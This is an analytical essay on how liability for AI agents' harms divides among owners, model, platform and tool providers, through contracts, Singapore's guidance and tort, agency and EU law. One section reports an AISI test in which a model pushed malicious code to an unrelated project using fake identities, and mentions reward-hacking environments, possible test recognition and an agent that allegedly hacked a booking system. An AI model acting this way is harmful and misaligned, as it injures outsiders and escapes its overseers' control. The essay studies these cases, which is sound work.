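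The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. A party that has to pay for an accident will prevent it if prevention costs less. The loss should therefore fall on whoever can prevent that kind of accident most cheaply.

Suppose a spending limit costs the retailer €20 in staff time and a notice to customers costs the tool provider €200. The retailer could have prevented the loss on this one purchase more cheaply. But if 50 customers use the tool, setting a limit for each would cost €1,000, while one notice to all of them would still cost €200. Calabresi was mainly interested in whole categories of accident, so the relevant comparison is the second, which favours making the tool provider pay for the loss. A fuller calculation would also count the other mistakes that spending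 limits prevent.

The party that could have prevented a loss most cheaply may have done nothing wrong. The supplier could have phoned the retailer for about €5 to ask whether it wanted 6,000 items, but charging the supplier €22,000 for not calling would seem unfair. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff offered a better test in 1972, asking which party is best placed to compare the costs and act on the answer. The supplier can't tell which large orders are worth a call because it doesn't know how much stock the retailer needs. The retailer does know, and the tool provider knows when it changes its units.

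The argument from benefit is that a party that keeps the gains from an activity should also bear the losses. Suppose the order saves the retailer €30 of a buyer's time and earns the platform provider €0.50, the model provider €0.10 and the tool provider €0.01. If each paid in proportion to its gain, the retailer would pay about €21,560 of the excess and the tool provider about €7.

A company that pays €7 after changing its units without notice has little reason to give notice next time. Defenders of the benefit ground can reply that it is meant to protect outsiders who gain little or nothing from an activity, not to measure fault. It explains why the supplier shouldn't lose money because the retailer uses an agent, but it is a poor way to divide the loss among the companies behind the agent.

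### Promises made and accepted

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, bases responsibility on promises. The essay applies Promise Theory, a way of modelling independent actors that began as a model of software for managing computers. Its argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can make a promise on behalf of anyone else.
2. A provider can therefore promise only its own best effort, which may not be all that the customer needs.
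3. The customer can refuse the service, accept part of it or arrange a second provider.
4. The customer is therefore responsible for accepting the service and for acting on the result.

Burgess calls the conclusion the Downstream Principle because whoever receives the service makes the last choice. The model provider is responsible for answering a prompt, and the agent for acting on the answer. Even if a tool returns false data, the agent is responsible for rejecting it. The owner has "the ultimate responsibility for its agents". By agreeing to terms and conditions, users also take on responsibility for safe use, which leaves providers responsible only for serious bugs.

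Responsibility for the purchase depends largely on what the tool provider advertised. If it promised a price for a single item, it broke that promise by switching to boxes. If it promised a price and a unit, the reply of €48 for 12 was accurate and the retailer's agent mishandled it. Burgess makes an exception for a tool that doesn't do its best to keep its advertised promises, and accepts that negligent policies on either side could shift the blame. Changing units without notice might well count as negligent.

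The Downstream Principle doesn't by itself explain why responsibility should stop at the retailer. The supplier was further downstream, since it received the order and could have refused it. Burgess avoids this result by treating the agent as a proxy for the people behind it. But then the owner is responsible because the agent acts on the owner's behalf, and the owner's place in the chain matters much less.

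It is also doubtful whether acceptance counts when the customer can't inspect the service. Burgess suggests that a customer who loses trust in a provider can watch it more closely or switch to another. Watching could have worked for the price tool, because its reply included the new unit. A second price tool would have been of limited help, since €48 for 12 and €4 for one are the same price per item, and the two tools would appear to agree unless the software also compared their units. The model is even harder to watch or replace, because the retailer can't see the provider's internal tests and has only a few major providers to choose from.

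Acceptance should therefore cover the risks that the customer knew about or could reasonably have discovered. A patient who consents to an operation does not accept a risk that the surgeon concealed. By using the agent, the retailer accepted that models make mistakes, which is why it should have set a spending limit, but it did not accept a particular weakness that the model provider had measured and did not disclose.

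| Ground | Who should bear most of the €22,000 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Retailer | It could have capped the order |
| Foresight | Retailer and tool provider, perhaps with the model provider | Both could have expected a wrong quantity |
| Cheapest prevention | Tool provider | One notice protects all its customers |
| Benefit | Retailer | It gains most from the agent |
| Promises | Retailer, unless the tool provider broke a promise or was negligent | It accepted the service and acted on the reply |

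The retailer appears in four of the five rows, but that count overstates the case against it because the arguments from control and from promises partly overlap. Both depend on the retailer's power to refuse.

### What each party in a supply chain can see

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh write that each company has an "accountability horizon", a point beyond which it can't see along the chain.

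The retailer knows who runs its price tool, but it may not know that the tool gets its data from a separate catalogue company. If the catalogue company introduced the boxes, the change may have surprised the tool provider as much as the retailer. The catalogue company may not know that agents use its data to place orders.

Reed and colleagues explain that warnings may not reach the user because a company may keep a known risk confidential for commercial reasons, or may not know that it has created one. A company that chose to keep a weakness secret can't fairly blame the retailer for failing to guard against it. If the company could not have discovered the weakness, it has a better excuse until it receives the first complaint.

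Poor visibility weakens the arguments from foresight and promises, because a customer can't foresee or knowingly accept what others have hidden. It weakens the argument from control much less. Even if the retailer can't see inside the price tool, it can cap its agent's spending, and the poor visibility gives it a good reason to.

### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does. He reasoned that people are responsible for a machine only if they can sufficiently predict and control it, and that neither the maker nor the operator can do this once the machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned. He concluded that blaming either would then be unjust, and that society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

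Johannes Himmelreich rejects the premise about control in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). He argues that commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon causes harm even when it makes its own decisions. Similarly, the retailer could have prevented a €24,000 order without being able to predict the plan that led to it.

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that responsibility covers several different practices and that people can adapt them to new technology. For example, the retailer can demand an explanation from the tool provider even if no individual there deserves blame. Peter Königs (2022) asks when responsibility gaps would occur and why they should worry anyone. Somebody could compensate the victim even if no one was at fault.

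These replies are convincing for the purchase. Someone could have provided or improved the notice, the spending limit and the model's tendency to ask questions, so there is no responsibility gap. Matthias has a stronger case when an agent does something that reasonable precautions would not have covered. The victim could still receive compensation, but might get no satisfactory answer about who had wronged them.

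### Three positions

Burgess is a clear example of the view that an agent's owner should be responsible for the harm it causes. This view gives an injured outsider an obvious party to approach first, and it gives owners a reason to limit what their agents can do. But it would also make owners responsible for defects they could neither see nor repair.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers of advanced AI should be strictly liable for harm arising from its distinctive dangers, which means paying even if nobody can prove they were careless. Developers would then have a reason to look for precautions that a court or regulator would not know to demand. In an ordinary purchase, though, such a rule could make the model provider pay €22,000 for an order it knew nothing about. The retailer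 would also have less reason to set a spending limit, unless its own carelessness reduced its claim.

Reed and colleagues, writing about regulated businesses such as banks, propose that several parties share responsibility according to each one's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The business that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible, so that a regulator would know whom to approach first. Microsoft, which sells AI services to such businesses, funded the research. A supplier would benefit from having its customers bear primary responsibility, though not from the proposal to consider suppliers' responsibility too.

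### The AI Security Institute exercise

An incident at AISI in July 2026 tests all three positions. AISI gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, and ran it 122 times with seven models. AISI acted as the agent owner, because it configured and ran the agents, and Anthropic provided one of the models, Claude Mythos 5. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the models' full abilities.

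AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI had the most direct control, since it could have closed the internet connection. It could probably also have prevented the behaviour most easily, because it already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. Its general security monitoring detected the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, made a similar criticism of several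 recent incidents: "You just don't test without monitoring." The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn called AISI's experiment reasonable practice but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

Foreseeability is a reason to assign some responsibility to Anthropic as well. AISI said it had not expected behaviour this severe, and admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others partly to its models' biased reasoning in favour of carrying on and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both failures in documents published with earlier models, so it could have foreseen this kind of behaviour, if not this particular case. That also makes it hard to present the incident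 as an example of Matthias's gap.

Anthropic had some control too. After the incidents, it asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default, check that tasks are solvable, state what is off limits and monitor runs in real time. It could presumably have asked for these measures earlier.

The argument from benefit supports duties for both bodies towards the maintainer, who gained nothing from the test, but it gives little guidance on how to divide those duties. On the promise-based account, the maintainer was the last person with a choice, yet it would be perverse to hold the maintainer responsible for being deceived. Burgess would make the agent, and ultimately its owner, responsible for clearing up any harm to third parties. AISI did much of this by working with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agents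 had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted.

Owner responsibility alone doesn't explain why behaviour varied so much between models. AISI's technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of a similar kind. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 32 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 1 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 5 and none for its Opus 5.5. Every model faced the same scenarios, so most of the difference probably came from the models, although some may have behaved differently because they recognised a test.

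Responsibility cannot rest with the developer alone either, because AISI chose the open connection, and the agent could not have reached the maintainer without it. Shared responsibility therefore fits the case best, with AISI answering for the test conditions and Anthropic for the model's tendency to behave this way.

### What each body took upon itself

AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October 2026. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) states that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected". This amounts to accepting responsibility for containment whatever the model does. But the October research is mainly about Mythos 5, and most of AISI's detailed admissions are in its August report, including the open internet access, the lack of purpose-built monitoring and mistakes in some of the task instructions.

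Anthropic's position changed more. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it called for "a broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely. By the end of August, it had also described faults in its own training. It had flagged over 10 per cent of its training environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards for cheating, and its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the warnings. It suspected that such faults had contributed to the incidents.

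In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) noted that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the usual safeguards were off. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic also pointed to the faulty instructions, which made legitimate success "very difficult, if not impossible". Even so, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and did not use the test conditions to excuse it. AISI's evidence supports that judgment, because in some runs the agent behaved the same way even when it had all the instructions it needed.

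Both bodies replayed the most serious run without real internet access, and their results help show how much control a warning would have given the owner. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of Anthropic's replays from early points, but in 13 per cent when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2 per cent of replays, or 5 per cent when the edited record made clear that the developers were real.

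Järviniemi and colleagues started their replays just before the model submitted the code. In its summary of earlier work, they inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued in every replay they observed, even though it usually said an attack would harm a real person when asked directly. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 replays.

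A clear warning at the start might therefore have helped, and AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone. But Anthropic edited the model's reasoning, not its instructions, so the 13 per cent figure doesn't measure how well an ordinary instruction would have worked. The late replays suggest that an owner needs a way to stop the agent without having to persuade the model.

Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer Anthropic models did better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. If Anthropic is right, developers can reduce this behaviour through training, which strengthens the case for holding Anthropic responsible for Mythos 5. If the newer models did better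 because they recognised a test, owners can't rely on them to behave as well in ordinary use.

AISI lacked the information about training that it needed to settle this, and both AISI and Anthropic were investigating an incident they had contributed to. AISI is sharing the records with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review. METR can ask questions and publish its judgement, but AISI and Anthropic are cooperating voluntarily. Under Bovens's definition, the review won't hold either of them to account unless they are obliged to answer.

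## Duties set by contracts and official guidance

A contract can turn voluntary cooperation into an obligation. If the retailer's agreement with the price tool's provider requires 30 days' notice of any change in units, the provider has to explain why it gave none. Official guidance can advise the retailer to ask for such a clause, but the clause binds the provider only once both companies agree to it.

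### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government launched version 1.0 of IMDA's framework on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents. The framework is advisory and sets no penalties.

Version 1.0 divides the supply chain into five parties: model developers, agent system providers, tool providers, the organisation that deploys the agent, and end users.

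IMDA holds that deploying organisations "remain accountable for the decisions and actions of agents", whatever the other parties do. The retailer therefore can't satisfy its finance director or the supplier by blaming the price tool. It may still recover money from the tool's provider, because IMDA leaves companies to divide obligations between themselves by contract.

Within the deploying organisation, IMDA suggests how four groups might share the work. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and what data they may access. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents and teach people to use them. Cybersecurity teams set the basic guardrails and attack the system to find weaknesses. Users follow the rules and report faults. The list is illustrative and doesn't include setting a spending limit. At the retailer, the leaders might assume the product team had set one, while the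 product team waited for the finance department to choose the amount.

IMDA advises the deploying organisation to settle obligations with outside companies in the contract, especially on security, performance and data protection. The organisation should also check whether the supplier's product has the features it needs for control, such as a separate identity for each agent and logs of tool calls. If the contract or the product falls short, the organisation can look for another supplier, build its own system or give the agent less to do.

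After feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June. The deploying organisation is still accountable, but the chain now has six parties because IMDA separated companies that provide platforms from those that build finished agents on them. If the retailer hired a software firm to build its agent on another company's platform, version 1.0 would have put both companies in the same group, even though only the software firm would know why the agent had no spending limit by default.

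Version 1.5 also advises organisations to require suppliers to disclose what their agents can do and how they handle data. It recommends a review whenever a model or tool changes, with lighter checks for small changes and a full review for large ones. In one case study, the accounting firm PwC Singapore makes the team that built a report-writing agent, rather than its users, responsible for watching for model changes. A similar team at the retailer could have retested the price tool after the switch to boxes, but only if it had known about the switch.

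In its framework, IMDA advises organisations that deploy agents but gives no comparable list of duties for model developers or tool providers. For example, it does not instruct tool providers to announce a change in units.

### What OpenAI expects of developers and customers

OpenAI proposed a more even division in its white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023). It named three main parties, the model developer, who trains the model, the system deployer, who builds and runs the agent, and the user, who starts the agent and gives it instructions. OpenAI suggested that developers shape the model's default behaviour, for example by having it clarify what the user wants. Deployers or users would check that the agent suits the task, and users would be able to shut it down at any time. OpenAI offered these practices as a starting point for agreed standards. It also argued that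 at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm.

OpenAI's closest current counterpart is a contract provision, Section 14 of its *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November. It covers "dots", the company's autonomous agents, and similar features. Customers decide what access, authority and instructions an agent has, and are "responsible for actions they [the agents] take". They must set appropriate limits and review what the agent does. They are also responsible for its purchases and must promptly report any errors to the bank or payment provider. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded these responsibilities as new on 30 September.

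If the retailer had used these features, it would have failed in one of its duties, because it set no spending limit. The section gives OpenAI no matching duty to make its model ask about an unclear unit, although the 2023 white paper treated default behaviour as the developer's job. A customer can enforce only what the terms promise, but the comparison is still somewhat unfair, since a company writes its terms to protect itself and may do far more for safety than they require.

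### Outputs, losses and notice

The business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic divide responsibility in similar ways. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the service terms above and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's main agreement with business customers.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The customer is "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" | The customer must judge whether outputs suit its purpose and when a person should review them |
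| Actions | The customer answers for what agents do on its behalf | The customer answers for all activity under its account |
| Quality | The service will match its documentation in all material respects | The service and its outputs come "as is", with no promise of accuracy |
| Limit on damages | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except in cases such as gross negligence | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months, even if Anthropic was negligent |
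| Notice of changes to the service | Required if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do | No set period for changed models, but 30 days for changed terms |

OpenAI replaced the agreement in January 2026. According to ConductAtlas, the new version keeps the 12-month limit and the customer's right to leave after a material reduction in service.

That right wouldn't help the retailer if an update made the model less likely to ask questions. The model could still do everything it did before, so OpenAI could reasonably say that the update hadn't reduced the service. Anthropic's main terms require it to give more notice of a price change than of an update that makes the model more likely to guess.

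Both companies also give an indemnity, which is a promise to defend customers against claims that the service or its outputs infringe someone's intellectual property, such as a copyright. This wouldn't cover the surplus stock, because the retailer lost its own money and no intellectual property was involved. Both companies also exclude claims that arise from combining their service with other companies' products, so even a copyright claim might not be covered if the agent uses outside tools.

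Customers indemnify the model providers in return. Under the May 2025 agreement, they must cover claims against OpenAI that relate to applications they build with its models. If the retailer had built its own agent and the supplier sued OpenAI over the order, the retailer would have to cover OpenAI's costs. Anthropic's customers must cover only claims about the data they supply or about use that breaks its rules. The 12-month limits don't apply to any of these indemnities.

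In April 2026, Google Cloud's list of services covered by its extra indemnity included its agent platform's programming interface when customers used it with generally available versions of Google's own models, such as Gemini (Google Cloud, 2026). A customer who ran another company's model on the platform couldn't have relied on that entry. According to an automated analysis by ConductAtlas, Google Cloud's customers must also cover claims against Google that arise from their applications, and no 12-month limit applies to what they pay. ConductAtlas also recorded that Google extended its use restrictions to AI agents in October, so customers may not use an agent for high-risk activities.

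Other software companies pass model providers' terms on to their customers. IPsoft requires customers to follow Google's and Anthropic's terms for its AI features, and also applies its own limits on liability. A retailer with a contract like this would have to follow the model provider's rules but might not have a claim against the model provider.

Tool providers' terms can be similar. Linear's *Terms of Service Changes* (2026) introduced new terms for its project-tracking software, which agents can call as a tool. Since July 2026, Linear must defend customers against intellectual property claims, and customers must cover claims arising from the material they submit. Limits on liability that used to protect only Linear now protect its customers too. This is fairer, but a shared limit gives more protection to whichever side is more likely to cause a large loss.

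### What a 12-month limit would leave the retailer

Suppose the retailer has direct contracts with both the model provider and the price tool's provider, and each contract limits liability to 12 months of fees. The retailer pays the model provider €300 a month and the tool provider €20 a month, so it could recover at most 12 × €300 = €3,600 from the model provider and 12 × €20 = €240 from the tool provider. The table compares these amounts with the shares based on causal contribution, which measures how much each company raised the probability of the harm.

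| Party | Share of the €22,000 by causal contribution | Share under the 12-month limits |
|---|---|---|
| Tool provider | €9,778 | €240 |
| Model provider | €4,889 | €3,600 |
| Retailer | €7,333 | €18,160 |

The company whose unannounced change did most to cause the order would pay about 1 per cent of the excess, because the size of a subscription is unrelated to the damage a wrong unit can cause. The retailer would struggle to collect even the €3,840 from the two providers, because it would first have to show that each had broken a promise, and the terms contain few. The providers could also argue that the surplus stock was an indirect loss, which both OpenAI and Anthropic exclude. The retailer could reply that overpaying for an order is clearly a direct loss.

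Anthropic's terms limit its liability even for damages it could have foreseen, as far as the law allows. Internal tests showing that the model often acted on unclear quantities would strengthen the moral case against the provider but would not raise the limit. OpenAI's terms make an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, which gives a customer a stronger legal argument if the company deliberately concealed a serious weakness.

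State of AI reports that 88 per cent of AI vendors limit their own liability, typically to 12 months' fees. It also cites March 2025 figures from TermScout, which analyses contracts, and Stanford's CodeX centre, in which only 33 per cent of vendors offered an intellectual property indemnity as standard.

Some limits are fixed amounts. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, which apply to sellers that supply it with product listings, cap OpenAI's total liability at $1,000. If the retailer's supplier sent in its listings and a fault at OpenAI caused boxes to be listed as single items, the supplier could recover at most $1,000 under the terms. None of these limits bind anyone who never agreed to them.

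### Dividing duties by layer

Cloud computing companies faced a similar problem when customers began running their own software on rented computers. They adopted the shared responsibility model, which divides security duties by layer. Amazon Web Services, for example, protects the buildings, the machines and the software that runs the cloud, while customers protect their data and decide who can access it. The division depends on the service. A customer who rents a bare server must update its operating system, but the cloud company does this for a managed database.

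This approach works well for some parts of an agent. The model provider can secure its servers, the tool provider can keep its service running, and the retailer can control who uses its account. If an employee publishes the retailer's password and a thief uses it, nobody needs to examine the AI model.

The division works because each layer has a documented job, and one company can usually check its own layer without knowing what the others are doing. But a model's behaviour depends on other layers and affects them. The price tool's reply becomes part of the model's input, the model's output becomes the sub-agent's instructions, and the sub-agent uses the retailer's permission to spend. In the failed purchase, the agent bought 6,000 items even though the tool quoted a correct price for a box of 12, the model provider's service ran normally, and the retailer's account had permission to order.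 Separate checks of all three could have passed.

A change in one layer can also alter the effect of a setting in another. A retailer's instruction to "order at the requested price" might be safe with a model that asks about units but become dangerous if that model is replaced by one that doesn't. IMDA warns that testing each agent separately can't predict how several will behave together, and that testing is even harder when an organisation can't see inside another company's system.

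The pharmaceutical company MSD, one of the case studies in version 1.5, deals with this by confining each supplier's agents to that supplier's platform by default. MSD is concerned that suppliers test their agents within their own platforms but may not have exhaustively tested actions that cross platforms. The rule makes responsibility much clearer, but the retailer could not adopt it completely, because its agent is useful only if it can take a price from one company and place an order with another.

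A better arrangement for the retailer would keep the layers for duties that one company can carry out alone, such as enforcing a spending limit. It would also name one company to test the whole combination. The platform provider is a strong candidate if it chose the model and the tools. If the retailer connected the price tool itself, only the retailer knows that the combination exists.

### Who holds each duty in the purchase

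The next table shows how the usual terms would apply to the purchase, assuming that the platform provider and the tool provider use terms much like those of the model providers, and that the retailer accepted the duties OpenAI sets for customers who use agents.

| Duty | Retailer | Platform provider | Model provider | Tool provider | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Must judge whether outputs suit its purchasing | No duty to test the retailer's setup | No duty to test for this use | No duty to test with agents | Retailer |
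| Limit | Must set appropriate limits | May offer settings | No duty | No duty | Retailer |
| Log | Must review actions, but need not keep a full record | May offer logs | No duty to keep an agent's log | No duty | **Nobody** |
| Notify of changes | No duty | Only if the service gets materially worse | Only if the service gets materially worse | Only if the service gets materially worse | **Nobody**, for a change of units or in how often a model asks |
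| Stop | Must oversee the agent | May suspend the service | May suspend the service | May suspend the service | Retailer |
| Compensate | Bears its own loss | Up to its limit, if it broke a promise | Up to its limit, if it broke a promise | Up to its limit, if it broke a promise | **Nobody**, above the limits |

In the row for stopping the agent, the retailer has a duty to act, but Anthropic and OpenAI have only the right to suspend a customer's access in an emergency or after a breach of their rules. Neither promises to step in when an order looks too large.

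The retailer could negotiate to fill the gaps. It might ask the tool provider for 30 days' notice of any change to the fields or units in its replies, and ask the platform provider to keep complete logs for as long as a contract claim is possible. It could also ask for a higher limit on damages for losses caused by unannounced changes. A tool provider that earns €240 a year from the retailer would probably refuse to risk €22,000, but sending one notice to all its customers would cost only about €200.

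A large model provider is unlikely to rewrite its terms for one retailer. The company that sells the agent has more reason to compete on its promises, and Loyal Agents, a research project, notes that this company can accept limited duties to its customers even when the model provider accepts none. For example, it could promise to test each new model version on orders with unclear units before switching customers over. If the company refused, the retailer could follow IMDA's advice and give the agent less to do, perhaps by letting it prepare orders that only the buyer can send.

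## Legal liability for what agents do

A limit on damages binds only the parties to the contract. If the retailer's agent harmed a stranger, the stranger could sue the model provider for more than the €3,600 that the retailer could recover. The claim would come under tort law, which sets out when one party must compensate another for harm even if they have no contract.

### What a claimant has to prove

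Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused harm of a kind that the defendant could have foreseen. In a product liability claim, the claimant must prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, but often not that the maker was careless. Strict liability for activities requires proof only that the defendant's activity caused the harm. Courts have traditionally reserved it for exceptionally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The law of agency makes one person, the principal, legally responsible for what another, the agent, does on the principal's behalf.

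| Doctrine | Claim against the owner | Claim against the model provider | Claim against the tool provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A careful business would have limited or supervised the agent | A careful developer would have found the weakness or guarded against it | A careful provider would have announced the change |
| Product liability | Usually none, unless the owner built the agent or changed it substantially | The model was a defective product or component | The tool was a defective product or component, and not merely a source of information |
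| Wider strict liability | Running the agent was exceptionally dangerous | Developing or releasing the model was exceptionally dangerous | Very unlikely to apply |
| Agency law | The agent acted within its authority, or the owner supervised it carelessly | The agent acted on the model provider's behalf | The agent acted on the tool provider's behalf |

The last row assumes that software can be an agent in the legal sense, which US law currently denies.

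Law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks US courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Claimants would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is harder while companies are still working out what reasonable safety practice is.

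Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that claimants don't always need to know how a model works. If a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from the event itself. That inference would help less with the order for 500 boxes, because any of three companies could have caused it.

Published reports of agent failures make similar failures easier to foresee. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an agent that lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5 while running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters. A business that now lets an agent spend without a limit would struggle to argue that an expensive mistake was unforeseeable.

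The retailer's own claim has a more basic problem because the retailer lost only money, with no injury or property damage. Lawyers call this pure economic loss. English, German and most US courts rarely award compensation for it in negligence unless the two sides had a special relationship, and product liability usually excludes it too. The retailer would therefore have to rely mainly on its contracts, whose limits would leave it to bear €18,160 of the €22,000 loss.

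### Where agency law fits

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it, and only a person or an organisation can be a legal agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) therefore uses agency law as a source of ideas for new rules, without arguing that it already covers software. Kolt notes that the Restatement qualifies its position on computer programs with the words "at present", and that some scholars would extend agency law to software with enough autonomy.

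Applying agency law directly to AI agents could leave owners with too little liability. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal has, so an owner who gave its software more freedom might be less liable. Kolt quotes Matthew Oliver's warning that operators could then avoid liability by failing to control their programs.

Kolt would assign liability according to how well each party could have prevented the harm and whether it has the resources to remedy it. Relevant evidence includes each party's access to safety tests, ability to change the agent and financial resources. The two considerations can favour different parties. A small tool provider could have prevented the retailer's loss with one notice but might be unable to pay €22,000, while the model provider could easily pay but had less chance to prevent the order. Kolt's approach needs a further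 rule to decide such cases.

Kolt finds agency law more helpful in deciding when liability should arise. Under the Restatement, a principal is liable if the agent's wrongful act was within its actual authority or the principal later approved it. A principal is also liable for carelessly selecting, training, supervising or controlling the agent. Axios describes an Australian case in which a user asked an agent to get a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The user had authorised a booking but not a hack, so the first rule wouldn't make the user liable. The second might, if the user had reason to expect such behaviour and did nothing to prevent it. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for the companies that design, deploy and supervise agents.

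Agency law limits this liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that the limit suits such unpredictable software. The limit is less of an obstacle if a court requires only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, and not the agent's exact plan. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for human agents and for machines already depends on foreseeable risks and the precautions taken against them, so an owner who took every reasonable precaution might still escape liability.

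The law also expects more of an agent with special skills. By analogy, a court could expect a product sold as a purchasing agent to handle units more carefully than a general assistant. Kolt warns that this higher standard might discourage large developers from building specialised agents and leave the work to smaller companies with fewer resources for safety.

Agency law also limits the use of sub-agents. According to the 2025 preprint of *Governing AI Agents*, an agent can typically appoint a sub-agent only if it reasonably believes that the principal has consented, or in an emergency when it can't reach the principal. A retailer that leaves its product's sub-agent feature on has arguably consented. It is much less clear what it would mean for software to hold a reasonable belief, so a rule for AI would work better if it depended on what the owner's settings allowed.

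These rules assume a single principal giving instructions. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that the other parties behind an AI agent undermine the goals of agency law, and that the law lacks adequate tools for dealing with them and should be adapted to do so. In the purchase, the model provider influenced whether the agent stopped to ask about the unit, although the retailer had never agreed to let the provider direct its purchasing.

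The retailer might also dispute whether it has to pay for the 500 boxes. If software is its owner's instrument, the agent's order counts as the retailer's. The United Nations has published a model law on automated contracting as a template for national laws. As Reed and colleagues summarise it, the system's user is responsible for the transaction unless the other party knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. If the retailer had never ordered more than 50 boxes, it could argue that the supplier should have queried an order for 500.

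A US Senate bill, S. 5051, would let people appoint agents to act for them on online platforms. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user.

### Roles under the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets duties in advance and lets authorities fine companies that break them. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act gives individuals no right to sue, although other EU laws may.

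The Act divides the value chain into three main roles. The model provider is the company behind a general-purpose model, the system provider is the company that puts an AI system on the market, and the deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority. In the purchasing example, the platform provider is the system provider, the retailer is the deployer, and the price tool's provider has none of the three roles.

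The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems, including logging, won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028. The retailer's model provider therefore currently has more duties under the Act than any other company involved in the purchase.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list. If the retailer started using its purchasing agent to rank job applicants, it would take over the provider's duties once they apply, even though it had built neither the model nor the platform.

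Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the 2026 amendments then require the original provider to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give the new provider targeted technical access for testing. But the original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

This exception gives platform providers a reason to rule out high-risk uses. A retailer that ignored the restriction would have a provider's duties without a right to the information it needed to meet them. That may be fair when the restriction is genuine, but it would be less fair if the platform provider advertised the agent for "any office task" and excluded recruitment only in its terms. Under related draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk, despite a disclaimer, if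 the provider's own materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

Gardhouse and colleagues criticize the Act mainly for assuming that each actor can manage its risks using assurances from companies further up the chain. An agent's risks depend on the tools and permissions it receives later, so the platform provider can't assess them all before a sale. The retailer can see the tools and permissions but may lack the technical means to monitor or override the agent. The duty to report serious incidents has a similar weakness. It depends on establishing a causal link to the system or model, which is hard when the evidence is spread among several companies.

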